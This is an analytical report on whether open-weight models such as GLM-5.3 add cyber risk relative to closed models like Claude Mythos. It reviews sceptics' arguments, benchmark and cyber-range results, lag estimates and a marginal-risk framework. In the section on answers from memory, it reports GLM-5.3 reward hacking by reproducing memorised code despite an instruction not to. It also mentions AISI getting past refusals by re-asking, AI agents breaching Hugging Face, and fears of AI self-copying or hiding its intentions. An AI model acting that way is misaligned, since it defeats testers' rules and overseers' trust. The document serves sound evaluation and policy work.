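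The argument is that better hacking tools won't earn criminals more money while another part of their work limits them. If a gang can break into 50 companies a month but has only enough people to negotiate with ten, a model that lets it break into 500 won't bring in more ransom until the gang finds more negotiators. Saxe points out that criminals also depend on brokers who sell access to networks and on services that move the money, but he draws the opposite conclusion because he expects AI agents to help with many of these jobs. The gang in the example would earn more if the model could negotiate too. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for models that only write exploits, but weaker for models that can carry out many kinds of long tasks.

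Tests can also make attacks look easier than they are. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Mythos as the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from beginning to end, a task that would take a human expert days. But simulations such as the one UK AISI and CAISI used have no staff watching for intruders. On a real network, staff may notice the attack and disconnect the machine. This protects a bank more than a small water company that has nobody monitoring its network.

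Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that Mythos was "a real technical advance" but that what people knew about its likely effect in the field did not justify the response. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos, whom Reuters did not name, said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking them, deciding which ones mattered and fixing them without breaking anything.

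The backlog is mainly a defender's problem, since an attacker can ignore it and use the first flaw that works. The same researcher said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes it easier for beginners to use. Vicens also reported some evidence against the sceptics. On 11 May Google had announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a zero-day, which it planned to exploit on a large scale.

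### Khlaaf's criticism of the Mythos claims

Heidy Khlaaf challenged Anthropic's claims soon after it announced Mythos Preview in April. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies. She noted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools, and she asked on X how much manual review the findings had needed. She argued that Anthropic presented its decision to withhold the model as a public service when the decision prevented outside experts from checking the claims.

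Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, read the 244-page system card, the technical report that accompanied Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he reported that the card's cybersecurity section contained no count of zero-days. The claim of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's blog post and the Glasswing announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* traced the number of severe flaws to an extrapolation from 198 reports that people had reviewed by hand. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of those reports.

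Anthropic has since answered some of this. The outside reviewers whose results it published in May confirmed most findings as real vulnerabilities, but agreed with the model's severity ratings much less often than the first 198 reports had suggested. Curl's maintainers had a worse experience. flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos* quotes Daniel Stenberg as saying that one of the five "confirmed" findings his team examined was a vulnerability. Three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

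No one has yet systematically answered Khlaaf's question about existing tools. Anthropic's best evidence is the FFmpeg flaw, but one example can't show how often Mythos does better than those tools.

Some critics were themselves careless with numbers. In June, flyingpenguin's *Mythos Glasswing board brief* (2026) compared 23,019 reported vulnerabilities with only 75 fixes. Most of the 23,019 were possible flaws that Anthropic had not yet sent to any maintainer.

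The brief's better point is that independent teams had reproduced Anthropic's showcase findings with cheap and open-weight models. One person who did so was the engineer who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code. Finding a flaw again is easier than finding it first, because the tester knows which program contains it. Still, if open models were already nearly as capable as Mythos, keeping Mythos closed protected people less than Anthropic implied. Sceptics can add that those open models had not led to a disaster. People worried about open release can answer that the ability was already out of anyone's control.

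Khlaaf's doubts are not typical of people who look for software flaws, according to tptacek, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Software security people "overwhelmingly" expected the best models to produce a flood of critical vulnerabilities, the commenter wrote, and were arguing only about whether Mythos was a big step beyond Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This is one person's impression. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), similarly argues that AI had been speeding up the search for vulnerabilities well before Mythos. The tester wanted more data before deciding how much the new model had changed.

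Khlaaf has also argued, in a September article for *Nature* listed by AI Now Institute, that AI companies should face independent oversight and real penalties, as aviation and banking do. In April she objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify its claims, which does not imply that she thinks publishing the weights of Mythos would be safe.

### The argument over rogue AI

Many of the security specialists who spoke publicly in September 2026 were responding to the fear that AI systems would escape their developers' control, rather than to the risk of misuse. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complaining that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's best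 models copying themselves and running elsewhere, because they need machines found almost only in data centres.

Tait's point is much less reassuring about open weights, since people who download a model can rent the machines. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, similarly argued that companies could monitor AI agents and limit what they were allowed to do, but a criminal running a downloaded model has no reason to do either.

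The break-in at Hugging Face fits the sceptical view better. Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached the company's data. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blamed faulty test environments for the incidents at AI companies and also argued that security standards several years old could have prevented them. But an attacker with a capable open model can look for the many organisations that don't meet those standards.

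### Commercial motives and earlier false alarms

Sceptics often point out that a frightening model is good publicity. Reuters found that Anthropic's description of Mythos, and its decision to invite only selected companies to use it, had raised the perceived threat and Anthropic's standing. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, thought people should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about their own models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, reported in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that a friend in security thought it "smells overhyped". But Marcus still thought Mythos might cause havoc, and he saw the difficulty of telling real warnings from marketing as a reason for government oversight.

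Alarming claims about its own model can also cost a company money. Alex Stamos, who told Hendrix that Mythos was "not the unbeatable cyber God", thought Anthropic had partly brought the June export order on itself by playing up the model. The sceptics have commercial interests too. Semgrep's chief executive, for example, runs a company that sells software for finding flaws in code, so Mythos is a competitor.

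The other common argument is that people have heard such warnings before. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April, Nathan Lambert recalled the alarm about open models when OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and wrote that both waves "came and went". ChinaTalk traces predictions of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" back to the early 2000s, and none has come true.

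Those false alarms are a reason to distrust the people who raised them, but they are weak evidence about newer models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. Lambert himself thought the cyber risk more tangible than the risks people had feared from GPT-4. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* rejects the claim that AI threatens human extinction, yet it notes that experts warned of a deadly respiratory pandemic for years before Covid and that governments did too little. It says cybersecurity is even less prepared for a rare catastrophe. Markets have kept ordinary losses manageable, but the insurance market Lloyd's has warned that losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. Most practitioners' experience is of everyday hacking, which can't show how likely such an event is.

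### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been fine

Lambert went further around the start of October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. He thought this open model had matched Mythos's ability, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. If somebody had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a leap in risk.

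He argued that the people most alarmed about open weights were predicting that current open models would cause substantial new harms "by crippling our cyber infrastructure". He called this prediction falsifiable because the models were now public, and he thought events would prove it wrong.

GLM-5.3's first month is poor evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April, though. Project Glasswing's members had been repairing their software for almost five months by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and those repairs would not have been in place in April. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small or that the delay had worked. A month is also a short time for criminals to build new tools and for victims to discover and report break-ins.

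Some of the reassurance in Lambert's April essay was also out of date. He had welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed models and open equivalents, but GLM-5.3 arrived in less than five. He had also guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at around $10,000 a day, which would prevent most attackers from using it. The Chrome exploit that Anthropic's researcher later got from a smaller GLM-5.3 cost about $20. Lambert had warned readers not to treat his estimate as fact, and had acknowledged that hacking might be the point at which releasing a text model's weights became morally doubtful.

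Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He largely stood by his claim but admitted, "I'm nervous about it. I'm not a cyber expert". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He thought it suited people who already expected a difficult period but understated the trouble to everyone else. He also gave more credit to members of the AI safety community who had spoken of a new era of instability without exaggerating it.

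He still expected the software industry to go through an expensive change in how it works, and he still trusted people to muddle through. He also repeated that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. As an example, he used an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built a website that could steal files from Firefox users. A hacker would also have to put such a site where people would visit it.

### Whether anyone predicted a disaster

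Critics had told Lambert that nobody in the AI safety community had forecast a true disaster, so he collected quotations from April. They vary a good deal in strength:

- Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". This is plainly a prediction of disaster, but one that depends on Mythos itself getting out.
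- Anthropic wrote on 7 April that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". That allows for disaster without predicting it.
- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought on 9 April that Mythos would give attackers zero-day exploits for almost all software, and that "it would be chaos".

Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable of the three, which is odd because "would be chaos" is a firmer forecast than "could be severe". None of the quotations gives a number or defines its terms. Only Wiblin's comes close to the prediction Lambert attributes to the other side, and events haven't tested it directly. Lambert replied to his critics that how people hear a warning matters as much as its exact words. That may be a fair complaint about public debate, but an audience's impression can't be tested as a forecast.

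Headlines can overstate the danger. *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* (Yildirim, 2026) reported on the Five Eyes statement of June, which told organisations that "breaches will occur". But every large organisation could suffer a breach in the same year without a catastrophe.

Some people who are very worried about AI also expect open models to cause turbulence rather than disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates dangers that society must act on before any harm appears from those it can respond to as they arise. A takeover by superintelligent AI belongs in the first group, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Criminal hacking with open models belongs in the second, and would cause "some number of billions of dollars in damage". This is close to what Lambert expects. The two sides may therefore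 agree more about the likely harm than their language suggests, and disagree about whether open models are worth billions in damage.

### What would count against the sceptics

Several people on the worried side have given dates, or something near to dates:

| Forecast | Made | When to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe: attackers begin automating their work with AI agents, probably this year | June 2026 | End of 2026 |
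| Five Eyes agencies: the timeline is months, not years | 22 June 2026 | No end date; June 2027 would be generous |
| Amodei: a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | September 2026 | March to September 2027 |

Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in his newsletter that Amodei's forecast was "not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the botnet would work, survive or escape the police. Amodei described what agents could do, so a year without such a botnet would weaken his forecast but not refute it. If one did appear, it would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view, but it would count against open release only if the agents ran on downloaded weights.

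Schneier has made a forecast that is easier to check. In September he described the record number of software patches as an example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicted that the number of vulnerabilities would keep rising as AI got better at finding them, then fall as it ran out of flaws to find, but he set no date. A fall in both vulnerabilities and attacks using new flaws would give the sceptics a good explanation of why the danger passed, but that explanation would fail if attackers exploited a growing share of the flaws before users could update.

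The end of August 2027 would be a fair time to judge the sceptics' view of open models, since the weights of GLM-5.3 will then have been public for a year. Three developments by that date would count heavily against the sceptics. Incident investigators might find that AI now plays a part in most serious break-ins, contrary to what Kaiser said in May 2026. They might also find people with little skill carrying out attacks that used to need experts. Or attackers might cause a situation where "public infrastructure is actually going down", which Lambert contrasted with technology companies having to work harder. A rise in reported vulnerabilities would not be enough, because sceptics expect that too.

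An absence of proven cases would be harder to interpret, because without a provider's logs, investigators may see the damage but never learn which model helped to cause it. Sceptics who rely on that absence would also need to show that total losses and outages had stayed near their earlier trend.

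## How close open models are to closed ones at hacking tasks

Lambert's argument that an openly released Mythos would have done little extra harm depends on GLM-5.3 being about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. On some tests it is, and on others it is well behind. In most estimates published in 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Much of the difference between estimates comes from the kind of task the testers chose.

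### What the tests ask and what they leave out

In the shortest tests, a model gets one self-contained problem, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model proves it succeeded by producing text that the tester hid behind a security flaw. Testers can mark these automatically, so they can use hundreds. CAISI's CTF-Archive has 285 difficult ones, drawn from a training platform at Arizona State University. But every challenge is designed to be solvable, whereas an attacker studying a company's website doesn't know whether it contains a usable flaw and has to judge when to give up and look elsewhere.

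Exploit-building benchmarks start after somebody has found the flaw. In Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench, the model receives a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' JavaScript code, with a known vulnerability and the patch that repairs it. The benchmark uses 41 V8 vulnerabilities, all from after 2023. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 16 flags are spread along the steps of exploit building, and the score is the share of available flags that the model captures. A model that scores 50% may therefore have crashed V8 nearly every time but rarely got further, rather than building complete exploits for half of the vulnerabilities. Because ExploitBench supplies the flaw and covers only one program, it can't show how a model would do against a water company's control system.

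Finding flaws is harder to score. CyberGym, a benchmark Z.ai uses to compare models on this skill, relies on crashes, and few crashes matter to an attacker. A company blog post, *GLM-5.3: New post-training and cyber benchmarks*, notes that the CyberGym paper reported 759 crashes and that manual checks confirmed nine of them as zero-days.

Cyber ranges are the tests most like a whole attack, but their designers have made sure that a route to the end exists. When a model stops halfway through a range, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

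CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, for its tests so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. That is the right way to compare ability, but the public can't use those versions. A criminal choosing between a filtered closed model and an unfiltered open one therefore faces a smaller gap than the one CAISI measured.

### The AI Security Institute's estimate

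In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It chose two models, each probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out: GLM-5.2, released in June, and V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

AISI first gave them 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites and cryptography. It had sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

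| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI used a subset of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the new models with older ones. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

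GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. The result for the hardest level is less certain because it comes from only eight tasks, or 40 attempts per model.

The open models did worse on AISI's ranges. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step corporate network, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro finished behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but V4-Pro was further behind on this range. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because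 it has fewer ranges.

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months, so the gap appears to have narrowed. Those earlier results were internal, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much of the change comes from the choice of models.

The four-month lag may also understate the gap between open and closed models. In April 2026, between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 matched the models from just before those jumps. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether later open models would make similar jumps.

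AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Refusals were only a minor obstacle. V4-Pro declined some tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking again.

### Building exploits

CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 in the same month, after running the downloaded weights on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. The scores below are percentages, with standard errors of about one point for ExploitBench and three for CTF-Archive.

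| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2's score was 60% of Mythos Preview's on the challenges but only 37% on exploit building. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

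To turn such scores into a single measure of cyber ability, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the design of school exams. The method assumes that every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. This method lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's hacking skill. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but lost heavily to it on ExploitBench, so no single ranking of the two fits both results.

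On this measure, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, as AISI had also found with its short tasks. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on that kind of work.

CAISI also had a reason to distrust public benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 also scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A model that saw a public test's problems during training can score higher than its real ability warrants, and this could affect CAISI's two main hacking benchmarks because both are public.

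Kimi K3 came next, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in the joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report, so a difference of two or three points between separate ExploitBench runs may not be meaningful. K3 never reached the final step of running its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

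K3 finished the range in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A criminal with a list of small companies may accept nine failures for one success, so an average of 17 steps can hide the risk.

#### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

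Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Both versions use the same base model, so Z.ai achieved the whole gain in about two months through post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches an existing model particular skills.

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the results:

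| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploit tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on CyberGym, where three leading models are within a point of each other. The test may have become too easy to separate them. Similarly, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure it. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 trailed by a wide margin at building exploits. Its admission is fairly credible because the company had a strong incentive to present flattering numbers.

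Anthropic chose the older Mythos Preview for its own comparison and found the two models almost level. On ExploitBench, Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. That is 12.2% against 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt was independent of the others, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, would be:

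√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points, so the results are consistent with either Mythos Preview being about six points better or GLM-5.3 being about three points better.

The attempts probably weren't independent, though. ExploitBench has only 41 vulnerabilities, so 410 attempts would mean ten at each, and a model that has failed nine times on one vulnerability will probably fail the tenth time too. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts always end the same way, each model has only 41 independent results and the margin of error grows to 14 or 15 points. Testing both models on the same vulnerabilities removes some of this noise from the comparison. Whether or not the attempts were independent, Anthropic's test can't distinguish the two models, which is a weaker finding than showing that they are equal.

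Anthropic also ran an internal benchmark on which a model succeeds by taking full control of the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview. With 100 tasks, that is four successes against six, far too few to rank the two models. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Four against zero isn't conclusive between two models either, since if two equally good models had four successes between them, one of them would get all four about one time in eight. But the fact that four models scored zero makes it more likely that GLM-5.3 really had moved ahead of earlier open models.

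Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments think a cheap rival is dangerous. But telling customers that the rival had nearly caught up with a model Anthropic had described as exceptional is poor advertising. Anthropic had also worked with ExploitBench's creators to measure Mythos Preview, so it probably knew how to get good results from its own model. If it put less effort into GLM-5.3, the gap would have looked wider than it was.

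The other ExploitBench scores support Anthropic on this point. Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two testers may have set up the benchmark differently. CAISI reported on GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Together, these results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for V8. They provide little evidence about other software, and by August Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model.

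### Attacks with many steps

Irregular, an AI security research firm, tests whether models can carry an attack through several stages. In its CyScenarioBench scenarios, which draw on real incidents, the model has to choose an attack route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures.

GLM-5.2 completed none of the long scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). It often scouted the network or exploited a first flaw and then got no further. Irregular thought its technical skill on short tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three did better on the long scenarios. GLM-5.2 also completed none of Irregular's open-ended research tasks, in which a model must find vulnerabilities in real software.

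*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a few months later, GLM-5.3 refused no requests and completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, more than any open-weight model Irregular had tested before. It used its access to one application to reach a company's internal services, built alternative connections when it needed them, worked across several machines at once and repaired its own tools when they broke.

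The best closed models were still well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another result of 12 out of 12. Irregular used different scenarios in each assessment, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but this would explain the whole gap only if GLM-5.3's scenarios were much harder.

Irregular thought GLM-5.3 was following a progression it had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 had only just reached the start of that progression in August, it was about eight months behind on long attacks. It may have been further along, so eight months is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Hacktron's PHP experiment, in which GLM-5.3 failed where two closed models succeeded, also fits a wider gap on long tasks.

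#### Answers from memory

Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

GLM-5.3 broke no rule in those runs, but the results may overstate how well it finds flaws. A model that has memorized a program's original code can spot an inserted flaw by comparing the two versions. This doesn't help with a zero-day in real software, because the memorized code already contains the flaw. It might help with an N-day if the model has seen the repaired code and the target still runs the old version.

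In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach the right answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score while ignoring a condition the score was supposed to reflect.

Pogorelec notes that closed models had also relied on remembered code, so the problem casts doubt on their scores as well as GLM-5.3's. Cutting off a model's internet access during a test doesn't solve it, because the model learned the code in training. A criminal has little reason to care whether a model obeys a tester's rule about memorised code, but a security team has much more if it gives the same model access to its network and tells it which machines to leave alone.

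### Why the estimates of the lag differ

On 16 October, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI had estimated a gap of about four months for the same model.

| Evaluator and date (2026) | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on ranges |
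| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on "The Last Ones" |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September (reported by Reuters) | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Closed models improve in jumps, which could explain most of the disagreement over how far GLM-5.3 lags behind them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex date from February, two months before Mythos Preview. An evaluator whose tests show GLM-5.3 just level with Mythos Preview will report a lag of about four months. An evaluator whose tests show it slightly weaker has to match it with an older model and will report a lag of six months or more, even though the difference in scores may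 be tiny.

The tests also cover different skills. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. AISI used its own short tasks and ranges to test GLM-5.2. If open models are weakest at exploits and long attacks, an index made mostly of exploit benchmarks should show a longer lag than a set of tests with many easier tasks. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months and AISI's of 4 to 7 are similar, but neither confirms the other because they compare different open models with closed models from different months.

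Evaluators also disagree about how far open models lag in general ability. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months across all subjects since January 2026. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, using some tests of its own. CAISI's figures imply that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking (about four months) than in general ability (about six).

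The Decoder, an AI news site, reported on a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking tasks models can complete, in terms of the time a human would need. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about the same 5.7 months, which implies that they could handle tasks roughly half as long as closed models could. If closed models improve faster, the same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability.

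By the end of October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in the tests by CAISI, Epoch AI and Irregular. These estimates go out of date quickly. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit results within two months, so plans based on the July figures would have been wrong by September.

### Budgets, surrounding software and running costs

The token budget an evaluator chooses can affect results more than the lag between open and closed models. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take humans about 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. If task length doubles every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. If an open model gained as much from a bigger budget, a patient attacker could make up the whole lag by using more tokens. But this doesn't always work. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 even with 100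 million tokens.

The software around a model also affects its scores. CAISI ran most of its long tests with a simple, standard harness, and AISI made no adjustments for the open models. These choices make comparisons fair, but a serious attacker would build software better suited to the task.

AISI compared what the models cost to run, using the prices that their developers advertise:

| Open-weight model and its closed match | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average short task that both always solved |
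|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $46 and about $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and about $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

V4-Pro did the short tasks for about a forty-fifth of the price of Opus 4.5. That saves money on work that both models can do reliably, such as checking thousands of websites for a common flaw. On the range, the price difference is mostly misleading, because a $1.19 run that stops early isn't comparable to one that gets much further. The advertised prices are a rough guide, because AISI ran the open models through other providers and says that actual costs may differ.

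These prices are what Z.ai and DeepSeek charge for requests to their own services, which they can monitor, and the $20.40 Chrome exploit was priced the same way. A group that wants complete privacy has to run its own copy of the model and pay for the machines even while they are idle, so a single exploit could cost it far more. The hardware might work out cheap if the group used it constantly for months.

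Costs also rise quickly with the difficulty of the target. According to Epoch AI, each one-click exploit that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's published security fixes cost roughly $1,000. That is about 160 times what GLM-5.2 cost per short task in AISI's comparison, but almost any criminal group could still afford it.

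## How test results become estimates of added harm

To estimate the harm an open release adds, researchers have to compare the damage attackers would do with and without the new model. Test scores help with only part of that comparison, because a cheap exploit doesn't necessarily lead to more damage. Researchers also need to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much each success costs the victim, and they know much less about those.

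### The marginal risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that judging the dangers of an open model requires a reference point, such as closed models, older software or a web search. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is already online. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, though a few were at companies with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

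They borrowed their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, which they applied to one cyber threat, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically:

| Step | What researchers have to establish | Answer in 2024 for automatic flaw-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups and states |
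| Existing risk | What harm these people can do without open models | Attackers need only one working flaw, and skilled ones already use automatic tools |
| Existing defences | What already protects people | Several layers of protection, searching for flaws before attackers do, and rewards for people who report them |
| Evidence of added risk | What open models change | No known case of malicious users succeeding with one |
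| Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the change | AI can extend automatic testing and help explain malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What must be true for the conclusion to hold | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and the balance doesn't shift dramatically as models improve |

Researchers describe the existing risk and defences before they look at the open model, which helps them avoid counting old harm as new. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little cyber risk at the time. Using the same steps, they were much more concerned about fake sexual images, because images made with open models had already harmed real people and good defences were hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, including the one on cyberattacks.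 Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't show on their own that open models had made society less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the added harm from hacking covered only the search for software flaws. They said that malware needed a separate analysis, and complained that people discussing the cyber risks of open models often lumped different threats together. Their estimate is therefore not evidence about models that can write exploits, such as GLM-5.3.

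Some of the 2024 answers are now out of date. The strongest open models of 2026 can find and exploit flaws, but this doesn't establish whether criminals have profited from them. Some of the assumptions have held up better than others. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones, but their lead is now only months, and Project Glasswing showed that many volunteer maintainers can't keep up with the repairs.

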